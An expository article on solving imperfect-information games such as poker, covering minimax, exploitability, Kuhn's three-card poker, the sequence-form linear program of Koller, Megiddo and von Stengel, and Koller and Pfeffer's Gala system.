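# Computing randomised strategies for poker from game trees: Koller and Pfeffer's method, its scaling limits, and abstraction

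## Hidden information, game trees and optimal play

Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player holds cards that the opponent cannot see. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) traces the founding work of game theory, by Émile Borel and John von Neumann, partly to a wish to explain bluffing mathematically. Two-player poker has, in a precise sense, a best strategy, and that strategy is randomised. With the same cards in the same situation, a player should sometimes bet and sometimes not.

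Even when such a strategy is known to exist, it can be hard to find. In *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* (1995), Koller and Pfeffer presented Gala, a program that takes the rules of a game and computes optimal randomised strategies in time polynomial in the size of the game. They used it to solve small poker games, but thought it unlikely that they would ever completely solve full-scale poker, because the full game is so much larger. Much of the later research has tried to get round that limit by shrinking the game or changing the algorithm. All of this work relies on a few ideas from game theory.

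### Why the methods of chess fail

A chess program builds part of the tree of possible continuations from the current position and scores each position where that part ends. It then works backwards, choosing the best move for itself at its own turns and the worst for itself at the opponent's. This is minimax search, and Koller and Pfeffer point out that programs for checkers, othello, backgammon and go used the same basic idea. Minimax relies on every position having a value that doesn't depend on what the players believe. Poker positions have no such value, because a bet with a weak hand works if the opponent thinks the hand is strong, and whether a sensible opponent thinks so depends on how often the bettor bets weak hands.

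Rock-paper-scissors has the same difficulty in miniature. A program that always plays Rock loses every round as soon as the opponent notices, and any other fixed choice fares no better. A program that plays each option a third of the time gives the opponent nothing to work with. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a variant in which a win counts double if either player chose Scissors. These are the payoffs to player 1:

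| Player 1 plays | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The best strategy for either player is now to play Rock and Paper with probability 0.4 each and Scissors with probability 0.2. Suppose that player 1 moves first, that player 2 moves without seeing the choice, and that player 1 searches one move ahead, as a chess program does. The search gives each of the three resulting positions its value under optimal play. All three values are zero, so the moves are tied, and player 1 cannot work out the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 from them. If player 1 breaks the tie by always choosing Rock, an opponent who knows this plays Paper and wins a point every round.

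Another mistake is to search only the positions that the player considers possible. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) illustrates this with a small game of Battleships in which each side's ship can lie in one of two places. The player knows where their own ship is, so a naive search starts from the two positions consistent with that knowledge. The player's ship lies in the same place in both, so the imagined opponent shoots at it, and the search predicts that the game will end within two turns. But the real opponent doesn't know where the ship is. The search should instead start from all four positions, including the two that the player knows to be false. Similarly, to play a pair of aces well in poker, a player has to work out what they would have done with every other hand, because the opponent's reply depends on it.

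### The game tree and its information sets

A *game tree*, also called the extensive form of a game, has a node for every state of the game and a branch for every move. The leaves give the payoffs. Every other node belongs to the player who moves there or to *chance*, which picks a branch with known probabilities. For example, in the three-card poker that Harold Kuhn published in 1950, the root is a chance node with six equally likely branches, one for each way of dealing one card to each of the two players from a jack, a queen and a king.

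The bare tree is enough for chess, but a poker tree must also show what each player knows. Kuhn represented this in 1953 with the *information set*, a set of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. For example, a player who holds the queen may be at the node where the opponent has the jack or the one where the opponent has the king. Both nodes belong to one information set, so the player must make the same choice, or use the same probabilities, at both. Koller and Pfeffer call a tree with marked information sets an *augmented* game tree.

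Information sets depend on what each player sees, so they can change while the tree's branches stay the same. In an example from Farina's *Foundations of extensive-form games* (2024), the dealer in three-card poker shows player 1 the opponent's card. The moves and payoffs don't change, but player 1's information set for the queen splits into two single nodes. In a game of perfect information such as chess, every information set is a single node.

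### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

A *pure strategy* specifies one move at each of a player's information sets. Koller and Pfeffer compare it to a how-to-play manual, in which one entry might be "with the king, after passing and hearing a bet, call". A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, so the player in effect picks a manual at random before the game. A *behaviour strategy* gives a separate probability distribution over the moves at each information set, so the player randomises during play, for example by betting with the jack one time in four.

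Choosing a complete plan at random before play (a mixed strategy) and randomising at each decision (a behaviour strategy) are equivalent only if the player has *perfect recall*, which means never forgetting past moves or observations. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice but has forgotten the first choice by the time of the second. A mixed strategy can play "left, left" half the time and "right, right" the other half. No behaviour strategy can do this, because the second choice cannot depend on the first, so the two will sometimes differ. A player who remembers the first choice can simply repeat it. Kuhn proved that in any game with perfect recall, mixed and behaviour strategies can produce the same distributions over the leaves. Farina warns that solving games without perfect recall can be intractable.

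### Equilibrium, value and exploitability

A two-player game is *zero-sum* if one player wins exactly what the other loses, as in poker when the house takes no fee. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing their own strategy while the other player's stays the same. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when both choose each option a third of the time.

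For zero-sum games of perfect information, Ernst Zermelo showed in 1913 that optimal pure strategies exist. Von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 covers hidden information too, provided that the players may randomise. Write u(x, y) for player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y. The theorem states that

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

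On the left side, player 1 commits to a strategy first and player 2 replies knowing it, while on the right side player 2 commits first. In rock-paper-scissors with pure strategies only, the left side is −1 and the right side is +1, because whoever commits first loses. With randomisation, both sides are 0, and committing first is no disadvantage. The common number is the *value* of the game, and a strategy that secures it against every opponent is an *optimal strategy*. In a zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies.

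*Exploitability* is the amount a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent strategy that hurts it most. Suppose someone plays the Scissors-counts-double variant but still chooses each move a third of the time. An opponent who always plays Rock wins 2 points a third of the time, loses 1 point a third of the time and ties otherwise, for an average gain of 1/3 of a point per round. No reply does better, so the exploitability is 1/3. An optimal strategy has exploitability zero. Programs for large games usually reach only an approximate equilibrium, and exploitability measures how far their strategies are from optimal.

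A player who uses an optimal strategy does not lose on average over many hands, provided the players alternate seats so that neither keeps a positional advantage. This holds even if the opponent has read the strategy in advance. Koller and Pfeffer thought this guarantee especially valuable for computer programs, since an opponent may get hold of the code or work out the strategy by playing against it long enough.

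The guarantee does not extend to beating bad players by much. Billings, Burch and colleagues write in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* that an optimal player's "purpose is to not lose". In rock-paper-scissors, the optimal strategy only breaks even on average against someone who always plays Rock. Playing Paper every time would win every round, but it would leave the player open to Scissors. An optimal poker player can profit when opponents make what Billings and colleagues call dominated errors, choices that no optimal strategy ever makes, such as folding an unbeatable hand. Players who make the right choices with the wrong frequencies need not lose money to an optimal opponent. For example, if optimal play bluffs with some hand one time in four, a player who bluffs with it every time loses nothing extra to an optimal opponent, though a more observant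 one could exploit the habit.

### Linear programs

A *linear program* is the problem of making a linear function as large or as small as possible while its variables satisfy linear constraints. "Linear" here means that every term is a constant or a constant times one variable, and that no variable multiplies another. Finding an optimal strategy for the Scissors variant is a problem of this kind. Let r, p and s be player 1's probabilities for Rock, Paper and Scissors, and let v be the payoff that player 1 can guarantee. The task is to maximise v subject to

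- p − 2s ≥ v (the opponent plays Rock),
- 2s − r ≥ v (the opponent plays Paper),
- 2r − 2p ≥ v (the opponent plays Scissors),
- r + p + s = 1, with none of the three below zero.

Three payoff constraints are enough, since a mixed reply earns only an average of what the pure replies earn. The solution is r = p = 0.4, s = 0.2 and v = 0. No strategy guarantees more, because multiplying the three inequalities by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and adding them cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 ≥ v. Those multipliers are the opponent's optimal strategy. This is an instance of *duality*. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and if both have solutions that satisfy their constraints, their optimal values are equal. In a zero-sum game, the dual of one player's program is the other player's, and von Stengel (1999) derives the minimax theorem from this fact in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person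 Games*. Standard methods, such as Dantzig's simplex algorithm, usually find both solutions together.

### Texas hold'em for two players

Most of the programs that followed Gala play Texas hold'em, usually the two-player ("heads-up") form. Before each hand both players make a forced bet, one paying the *small blind* and the other the *big blind*, which is twice as much. The dealer gives each player two private cards, and the *preflop* round of betting follows. Then the dealer turns up three shared cards (the *flop*), a fourth (the *turn*) and a fifth (the *river*), with a round of betting after each stage. On their turn, a player can *fold* and give up the pot, *call* to match the opponent's bet, *check* if there is no bet to match, or bet or raise. If nobody folds, the players show their cards, and the pot goes to whoever can make the better five-card hand from their own two cards and the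 shared five. Just after the deal, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 hands, so each preflop information set contains 1,225 nodes.

In *limit* hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three options. The University of Alberta thesis chapter *Texas Hold'em* uses a typical scale, with blinds of 1 and 2 units, bets and raises of 2 units in the rounds before and immediately after the flop (the *small bet*), and 4 units on the turn and river (the *big bet*). A round allows at most four bets, and before the flop the big blind counts as the first.

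*No-limit* hold'em has no fixed bet sizes. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, describes the rules of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where a player may bet any whole number of dollars from a minimum up to their entire stack. The minimum is the big blind or, if someone has already bet in that round, the size of the previous bet. A player may always go *all-in*, betting everything they have left, even when that is less than the minimum. In 2007 the competition used blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $1,000, which gave the first player to act nearly a thousand possible raises. The competition resets the stacks after every hand, so each hand is a new instance of the same game.

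Researchers measure results at limit hold'em in *small bets per hand*. The small bet equals the big blind, so a player who folds every hand loses 0.5 small bets in one seat and 1 in the other, or 0.75 on average. Bowling and colleagues cite a benchmark that a professional hopes to win about 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 0.05 small bets, from a weaker opponent. Differences of that size take many hands to detect because the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 small bets. Even after 100,000 hands, the margin of error on the average is about 0.03.

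Match results can also mislead about how close a program is to optimal play. Bowling and colleagues computed the exploitability of a series of older competition programs, meaning how much each would lose to its worst possible opponent, and also played them against a nearly optimal program. The University of Alberta's 2009 entry lost 0.019 small bets per hand to the nearly optimal program, slightly less than the 0.023 lost by its 2008 predecessor. But the 2009 entry was more exploitable, at 0.441 compared with 0.267 for the older program.

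## Three-card poker: from a matrix of strategies to a linear program over sequences

Harold Kuhn's three-card poker is small enough to solve by hand, but its players still have to bluff. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn kept real poker's antes, betting and hidden cards and cut the rest so that he could list every optimal strategy. Koller and Pfeffer used the same game to explain their method, then tested the method with larger decks.

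### The rules and the tree

Each player antes one dollar and receives one card from a deck of three: a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 then bets one more dollar or passes. After a bet, player 2 calls or folds. After a pass, player 2 can also pass, which ends the hand, or bet, and then player 1 calls or folds. Kuhn used only the words "bet" and "pass", so his players "pass" when they fold and "bet" when they call. The betting can take five courses:

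| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins $1 |
| pass | bet | fold | player 2 wins $1 |
| pass | bet | call | higher card wins $2 |
| bet | fold | | player 1 wins $1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins $2 |

The subtree below each deal has the same shape, with nine nodes. Four are decision nodes (player 1's opening, player 2's reply to a pass, player 2's reply to a bet, and player 1's answer to a bet) and five are leaves. A deck of k cards allows k(k − 1) deals, so the tree has 9k(k − 1) + 1 nodes, including the chance node at the root. For three cards, the total is 55.

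The 24 nodes at which a player moves form twelve information sets of two nodes each. Player 1 has six, one for each card at the opening and one for each card after passing and then facing a bet. Player 2 also has six, one for each card after a pass and one for each card after a bet.

### Why move probabilities make the payoff nonlinear

The obvious way to look for an optimal strategy is to use one variable for each information set, giving the probability of betting or calling there. Let b be the probability that player 1 bets with the queen at the opening, c the probability that player 1 calls with the queen after passing, and s the probability that player 2 bets with the jack after a pass. One of the six deals gives player 1 the queen and player 2 the jack. In that deal, the course pass, bet, call has probability (1 − b) × s × c and pays player 1 two dollars, so it contributes

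2 × 1/6 × (1 − b) × s × c

to player 1's expected payoff. The factor s is harmless, because it becomes a plain number once player 2's strategy is fixed. But (1 − b) × c is a product of two of player 1's own variables, so even the best reply to a known opponent is a nonlinear problem.

Farina (2021), in *Representation of strategies in tree-form decision spaces*, points out that such products make the expected payoff non-convex. A search that makes only small improvements can then get stuck. Suppose player 1 always bets with some card but would fold it in the second round after passing. Passing slightly more often may lower the payoff because of these folds, even if passing and then calling would be the best plan.

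The trouble arises because player 1 can move twice in one hand. Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games*, studied games in which each player moves once. Chance picks a state, player 1 sees it and moves, and player 2 sees the move but not the state and replies. Such a game can be written as a linear program whose variables are move probabilities. With ten states, two moves and two replies, Ponssard's formula gives a program with a 22 by 14 matrix, while the matrix of pure strategies is 1,024 by 4. Ordinary poker has repeated rounds of betting, so it needs a more general formulation.

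### The normal form

The standard solution in game theory was to randomise over complete plans. The *normal form* is a payoff matrix A with a row for each pure strategy of player 1 and a column for each pure strategy of player 2. Each entry is player 1's expected payoff when the players follow those two strategies. If the vector x lists the probabilities of the rows and y those of the columns, player 1's expected payoff is x'Ay, where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. The formula multiplies each entry by the probabilities of its row and column and adds the results. It never multiplies two of player 1's variables together, so the kind of linear program that solves rock-paper-scissors works here too.

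For each card, player 1 has three plans: bet; pass, then fold to a bet; or pass, then call a bet. All plans that open with a bet count as one, whatever they specify for after a pass. With k cards, this gives player 1 3^k pure strategies. Player 2 has two possible replies to a pass and two to a bet, which makes four plans per card and 4^k pure strategies. The matrix for three cards is therefore 27 by 64.

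To fill in one entry, suppose that player 1 always passes and then calls only with the king. Player 2 bets after a pass with the jack or the king, and calls a bet only with the king. Player 1's results in the six deals are:

- jack against queen, −1; jack against king, −1;
- queen against jack, −1, because player 1 folds to a bluff; queen against king, −1;
- king against jack, +2, because player 1 calls the bluff; king against queen, +1.

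The sum is −1, so the entry is −1/6.

Kuhn avoided most of this work by using what he called "poker sense". Nobody should call with the jack or fold with the king. Once both players know that, opening with a bet on the queen gains player 1 nothing extra, since the jack will fold and the king will call. Arguments like this reduced the matrix to 8 by 4, which Kuhn then solved. But they depend on insight into one small game, so a general program has to handle the full matrix.

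With eight cards, the matrix has 6,561 rows and 65,536 columns, or about 430 million entries, although the tree has only 505 nodes. The matrix is this large because a player's decision with the jack doesn't restrict the decision with the queen. A complete plan can combine any choice for one card with any choice for the other, so the numbers of choices multiply. These combinations are useless in play, because a player never holds both cards in the same hand. Von Stengel calls information sets like those for the jack and the queen parallel.

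### Sequences and realisation weights

The *sequence form* lists the choices for each card side by side instead of combining them. A *sequence* consists of the moves that one player makes on a path through the tree, leaving out the moves of chance and of the opponent. Moves at different information sets count as different moves, so "pass with the jack" and "pass with the queen" are separate sequences. Player 1 has thirteen:

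- the empty sequence, which stands for having made no move yet;
- J bet; J pass; J pass, fold; J pass, call;
- Q bet; Q pass; Q pass, fold; Q pass, call;
- K bet; K pass; K pass, fold; K pass, call.

Player 2 never moves twice in a hand, so every sequence except the empty one is a single move. With the jack, for example, the four sequences are pass after a pass, bet after a pass, fold after a bet, and call after a bet. Four sequences for each of the three cards, plus the empty one, also make thirteen. With k cards, each player has 4k + 1 sequences.

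The variable for a sequence is its *realisation weight*, the product of the player's own move probabilities along it. If player 1, holding the queen, passes with probability 1 − b and then calls with probability c, the weight of "Q pass, call" is (1 − b) × c. The product that made the payoff nonlinear is now a single variable. Koller and Pfeffer describe the weight as the conditional probability that the player makes these moves, given that the deal and the opponent's moves allow them.

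The weights cannot be chosen freely, since they have to come from some strategy. Writing x(J bet) for the weight of "J bet", and so on, player 1's constraints are:

- x(empty) = 1
- x(J bet) + x(J pass) = x(empty)
- x(J pass, fold) + x(J pass, call) = x(J pass)
- x(Q bet) + x(Q pass) = x(empty)
- x(Q pass, fold) + x(Q pass, call) = x(Q pass)
- x(K bet) + x(K pass) = x(empty)
- x(K pass, fold) + x(K pass, call) = x(K pass)

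No weight may be negative. The equations are flow constraints, meaning that the weight arriving at an information set equals the total weight leaving it. The weights add up to 1 separately for each card, because the probability of being dealt that card is accounted for elsewhere. In matrix notation, the seven equations are Ex = e, where E has seven rows and thirteen columns, and e is a 1 followed by six zeros. Player 2's equations, Fy = f, have the same dimensions. One of them, for example, requires the weights of "J pass after a pass" and "J bet after a pass" to add up to 1.

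As Farina explains, the vectors x that satisfy the constraints form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are the pure strategies. The normal form needs a variable for each of the 27 corners, while the sequence form describes the same solid by its equations, which are far fewer than its corners.

### The payoff matrix of the sequence form

The new matrix A has a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's. If a pair of sequences leads to a leaf, the entry is the payoff there times the probability of the chance moves on the way. If several leaves share the same pair, their weighted payoffs are added. In three-card poker every deal has probability 1/6, and each leaf has its own pair. Some of the entries are:

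| Player 1's sequence | Player 2's sequence | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Q bet | J fold after a bet | 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 |
| Q bet | K call after a bet | 1/6 × (−2) = −1/3 |
| Q pass, call | J bet after a pass | 1/6 × 2 = 1/3 |
| J pass, fold | K bet after a pass | 1/6 × (−1) = −1/6 |
| J pass | Q pass after a pass | 1/6 × (−1) = −1/6 |
| Q bet | J bet after a pass | 0 |

The last pair is impossible, because player 2 cannot respond to a pass when player 1 has bet. Koller and Pfeffer print the entry in the first line as 1, without the weight for the deal. The expected payoff is again x'Ay, because the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of player 1's weight, player 2's weight and the probability of the chance moves.

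The matrix is 13 by 13, and 30 of its 169 entries are nonzero, one for each leaf. With larger decks the advantage over the normal form grows quickly:

| Cards | Nodes in the tree | Normal form | Sequence form | Nonzero entries in the sequence form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 27 × 64 | 13 × 13 | 30 |
| 8 | 505 | 6,561 × 65,536 | 33 × 33 | 280 |
| 52 | 23,869 | about 6 × 10^24 by 2 × 10^31 | 209 × 209 | 13,260 |

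In any game, a player has at most one sequence for each node of the tree and one constraint for each information set, so the sequence form grows at most linearly with the size of the tree. A program can build it in a single pass over the tree.

### From a best reply to one linear program

Suppose first that player 2's weights y are known. Then Ay is a list of thirteen numbers, one for each of player 1's sequences, and player 1's best reply solves the linear program

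maximise x'(Ay) subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0.

Player 2 wants to choose y so that this maximum is as small as possible. That is a minimum of a maximum, which is not yet a linear program. Duality removes the difficulty. The dual of player 1's program has the same optimal value, but it is a minimisation:

minimise e'p subject to E'p ≥ Ay.

Here E' is E with its rows and columns exchanged, and p contains one variable for each of player 1's seven equations. The variable p(start) belongs to the first equation, and the other six belong to the information sets. Since e is a 1 followed by zeros, e'p is just p(start). For the queen, with p(Q, 1) for the opening and p(Q, 2) for the second decision, the inequalities are:

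- p(Q, 1) ≥ Ay at "Q bet"
- p(Q, 1) − p(Q, 2) ≥ Ay at "Q pass"
- p(Q, 2) ≥ Ay at "Q pass, fold"
- p(Q, 2) ≥ Ay at "Q pass, call"

The jack and the king each have four inequalities of the same form, and the empty sequence requires p(start) ≥ p(J, 1) + p(Q, 1) + p(K, 1). Working backwards through player 1's decisions gives the smallest p that satisfies them all. At the second decision, p(Q, 2) is the larger of the payoffs from folding and calling. At the opening, p(Q, 1) is the larger of the payoffs from betting and passing, where the payoff from passing includes p(Q, 2) for the hands that continue. So the dual variables are the values of player 1's information sets under the best reply, weighted by the chance of reaching them when player 1 plays towards them.

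Now let y vary. Player 2 minimises over y a quantity that is itself a minimum over p, and two nested minimisations are the same as one minimisation over both sets of variables:

minimise e'p subject to E'p − Ay ≥ 0, Fy = f, y ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, because A is a table of fixed numbers and no variable multiplies another. Its solution gives player 2's optimal weights and the value of the game. The dual of the whole program is player 1's problem,

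maximise f'q subject to Ex = e, F'q − A'x ≤ 0, x ≥ 0,

where q holds the corresponding values for player 2's information sets.

For three cards the program has 20 variables (seven in p and thirteen in y), seven equations and thirteen inequalities, not counting the requirement that y is not negative. For eight cards it has 50 variables, while the program for the normal form of the same game has 65,537. Koller and Pfeffer state a general theorem that, for any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, solving one linear program gives the optimal strategies, and the numbers of variables and constraints grow only in proportion to the size of the game tree. The simplex algorithm usually solves such programs quickly, and other algorithms guarantee a running time that is polynomial in the size of the program, and therefore of the tree.

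### The solution and its bluffs

A computer can solve the program as it stands, but solving it by hand is easier if we first use Kuhn's observations. Player 2 always bets or calls with the king, always folds the jack to a bet, and passes with the queen after a pass. Two unknowns remain: s, the probability of betting with the jack after a pass, and t, the probability of calling a bet with the queen.

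The following are player 1's payoffs for each card, summed over the two cards that player 2 may hold. We multiply by 1/6, the probability of each deal, at the end.

- Jack: betting gives −1 − 3t, and passing and folding gives −2.
- Queen: passing and folding gives −2s, and passing and calling gives s − 1.
- King: betting gives 2 + t, and passing and calling gives 2 + s.

For example, a bet with the jack wins 1 if the queen folds, loses 2 if the queen calls, and loses 2 to the king, for a total of (1 − t) − 2t − 2. Player 1 picks the better option for each card, so player 2 has to minimise

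max(−1 − 3t, −2) + max(−2s, s − 1) + max(2 + t, 2 + s).

The first term is at least −2 and the third at least 2 + s. The second is at least any weighted average of its two parts, so it is at least 2/3 × (−2s) + 1/3 × (s − 1) = −s − 1/3. When the three bounds are added, s cancels and the total is −1/3. Player 2 reaches this bound only with s = t = 1/3. Dividing by 6 gives the value of the game, −1/18, so Player 1 loses about 5.6 cents a hand on average. Kuhn attributed this loss to Player 1 having to take the initiative.

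The multipliers 2/3 and 1/3 are part of an optimal strategy for player 1: always pass at the opening, call a bet with the king, fold the jack, and with the queen fold two times in three and call one time in three. It is one of infinitely many. Kuhn found that player 1 may choose any probability g between 0 and 1 for betting with the king at the opening, provided that the other choices match it. The full set of realisation weights is:

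| Player 1's card | bet | pass | pass, fold | pass, call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | g/3 | 1 − g/3 | 1 − g/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | 1 | (2 − g)/3 | (1 + g)/3 |
| King | g | 1 − g | 0 | 1 − g |

In the first column, player 1 bets with the jack a third as often as with the king, so when player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, the bet is a bluff one time in four. Calling wins 2 with probability 1/4 and loses 2 with probability 3/4, an average loss of 1, the same as folding, so player 2 gains nothing by calling more or less often. Player 1 faces the same odds after passing with the queen and seeing player 2 bet, because player 2 bets with every king and with one jack in three.

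Player 2's optimal strategy is unique. Against it, player 1's plans have these average payoffs, given the card:

| Player 1's card | bet | pass, then fold to a bet | pass, then call a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | −3/2 |
| Queen | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| King | 7/6 | 2/3 | 7/6 |

An optimal strategy mixes only plans that tie for the best payoff in their row. The average of the three best payoffs is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3, which is again −1/18.

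Kuhn drew attention to bluffing and to its opposite, *underbidding*, which here means passing with the king. Every optimal strategy for player 1 with g strictly between 0 and 1 uses both. Neither needs a psychological explanation, because both follow from the payoffs and the hidden cards. Both also depend on the stakes. If a is the ante and b now stands for the size of the bet, player 2 bluffs with the jack with frequency b/(2a + b) when the bet is smaller than twice the ante. With a bet smaller than the ante, player 1 has a single optimal strategy, which always bets the king and bluffs with the jack at that same frequency. With a bet between one and two antes, player 1 never bets at the opening. Player 1 can therefore choose g only because Kuhn set the bet equal to the ante. When the bet is exactly twice the ante, neither player bluffs and the game is worth 0.

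### From weights back to moves

To play the solution, a program must turn the weights back into move probabilities by dividing the weight of each sequence by the weight of the same sequence without its last move. With g = 1/2, for example, player 1's weights for the king are 1/2 for "bet", 1/2 for "pass" and 1/2 for "pass, call". The probability of calling after a pass is 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1, so player 1 always calls. With the queen, the weights are 1 for "pass" and 1/2 for "pass, call", so player 1 calls half the time.

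The division also explains a simplification that Kuhn called "striking". In the normal form, he found twelve basic optimal mixed strategies for player 1. Averaging these gives all the others, and the full set has five dimensions. Expressed as move probabilities, the optimal strategies form a single line, described by g. Many mixed strategies have the same realisation weights. These strategies lead to every leaf with the same probability, whatever the opponent does, and the sequence form represents them all by one vector. A simplex solver will normally return one end of player 1's line, g = 0 or g = 1.

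If g = 1, the weight of "K pass" is zero and the division is 0/0. Von Stengel notes that any move probabilities will then do, because the player's own earlier moves prevent the information set from being reached. Even a rule to fold the king after passing with it would not change the strategy's guaranteed payoff.

A similar freedom arises when the opponent makes a mistake, and it matters more in practice. The linear program guarantees only the value of the game from the start, so an optimal strategy may give back some of what the opponent has just lost. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, credit Koller and Pfeffer with pointing out that the solutions need not be sequentially rational, or sensible at every information set. Miltersen and Sørensen modified the linear programs to produce a *sequential equilibrium*, which excludes such play.

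### Where perfect recall comes in

The constraint for an information set uses the weight of the sequence that leads there, so there must be exactly one such sequence. Perfect recall ensures this. In three-card poker, for example, both nodes at which player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet follow the same sequence, "Q pass".

Suppose instead that player 1 forgets the card after passing. The three information sets for the second decision merge into one, and three different sequences lead to it: "J pass", "Q pass" and "K pass". Player 1 must now call with the same probability whatever the card was. For the jack and the queen, this requires

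x(J pass, call) ÷ x(J pass) = x(Q pass, call) ÷ x(Q pass).

Clearing the fractions gives products of variables on both sides, so the condition reintroduces the nonlinearity that the sequence form removed.

No reformulation is likely to avoid this in general. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, even when the opponent has perfect recall. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP, and nobody has found such an algorithm. Koller and Megiddo also showed that the best behaviour strategy may need irrational probabilities. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has a rational one, so a strategy that needs irrational probabilities cannot be the exact solution of such a program.

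According to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), finding the optimal strategy is NP-hard even in one-player games of imperfect recall, and even if an answer within a fixed margin of error is good enough. This remains true in *timeable* games, in which the player may forget what happened but can always tell how much time has passed.

A game with imperfect recall may also have no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) gives a two-player zero-sum example, so the minimax theorem does not hold for such strategies. Some later poker programs nevertheless gave their players imperfect recall deliberately to save memory.

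### Who found the method

Several people arrived at the central idea independently. Romanovsky's three-page note in a Soviet journal, *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (1962), gave the linear-size result for zero-sum games ("complete memory" is perfect recall). According to von Stengel's survey, English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. The economist Reinhard Selten defined strategies over sequences in 1988, for theory rather than computation.

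Koller and Megiddo's 1992 paper contained both the hardness proof and a polynomial-time algorithm for games with perfect recall. The algorithm used realisation weights for one player but kept pure strategies for the other, so its linear program had few variables but possibly exponentially many inequalities. The *ellipsoid method* can solve such a program without listing every inequality, because each step needs only one that the current candidate violates. The algorithm can find that inequality by computing the opponent's best reply from the tree.

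Using sequences for both players made the entire program small. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel presented this version in a 1994 conference paper, and von Stengel (1996) developed it in full in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*. Gala implements the 1994 algorithm, which Koller and Pfeffer call the first practical algorithm for finding optimal randomised strategies in two-player zero-sum games of imperfect information.

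### Two-player games that are not zero-sum

Poker stops being zero-sum if the house keeps a share of each pot. The two players then need separate payoff matrices, A for player 1 and B for player 2. The step that merged the two minimisations no longer works, because player 2 can't maximise their own payoff by minimising player 1's.

The sequence form still describes the equilibria compactly. The weights x and y form an equilibrium if there are vectors p and q such that

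- Ex = e, Fy = f, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0;
- E'p − Ay ≥ 0 and F'q − B'x ≥ 0;
- x'(E'p − Ay) = 0 and y'(F'q − B'x) = 0.

The last line is new. All the numbers in it are at least zero, so each product can be zero only if, for every sequence, either the weight is zero or the matching inequality holds with equality. Players therefore give positive weight only to sequences that belong to a best reply. Such a system is called a *linear complementarity problem*. Its size, like that of the linear program for zero-sum games, grows linearly with the size of the tree.

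Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed that Carlton Lemke's 1965 algorithm finds a solution. It adds an artificial variable that makes the system easy to satisfy at the start. Each step then brings one variable into the solution and removes another, while preserving the complementarity condition, until the artificial variable reaches zero. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2000) presented a version in *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* that starts from an arbitrary guess about how both players will behave. The artificial variable is the weight still given to that guess. It goes from 1 to 0, though it may rise temporarily on the way.

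The better-known Lemke–Howson algorithm for payoff matrices doesn't work on the sequence form, because it starts by selecting one pure strategy, and a pure strategy in the sequence form generally involves several sequences.

Lemke's algorithm is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Von Stengel reports that the related Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponential time on some specially constructed games, although this doesn't seem typical. The equilibrium that Lemke's algorithm finds is also less useful to a player than a solution of a zero-sum game, because the game may have other equilibria with quite different payoffs. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that finding the equilibrium with the largest total payoff is NP-hard, even for a game given directly as a pair of matrices.

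## Gala: Koller and Pfeffer's system and its experiments

Before a linear program can solve a game, someone must draw the game's tree and mark its information sets. Doing this by hand is tedious even for the 55 nodes of three-card poker, and impractical for thousands. With Gala, the system that Koller and Pfeffer presented in 1995, the user instead writes the game's rules in Gala's own language. The program then builds the augmented game tree, computes optimal strategies and displays them in a readable form.

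### Writing down the rules

Gala's language is based on Prolog, in which a programmer states conditions and the system finds whatever satisfies them. Barney Pell had proposed a language of this kind in 1992, but for two-player, chess-like board games with no hidden information. Gala also covers chance, hidden information, arbitrary payoffs and any number of players.

Koller and Pfeffer's main example is *blind tic-tac-toe*. The players take turns to fill a square of the grid, and on each turn a player may write either an x or an o. The opponent learns which square the player filled but not which mark it contains. Whoever completes a line of three identical marks wins. The full description takes 13 lines of code, and three basic commands in it, which Koller and Pfeffer call primitives, define the tree:

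| Primitive | Use in blind tic-tac-toe | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| choose | the player picks an empty square and either an x or an o | adds a node with one branch for each legal move |
| reveal | the opponent learns the position of the square | adds a fact to what the opponent knows, which affects later information sets |
| outcome | a completed line wins, and a full board is a draw | adds a leaf |

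(One sentence in the paper has the player reveal only the mark, but the code and the statement of the rules both reveal only the square.)

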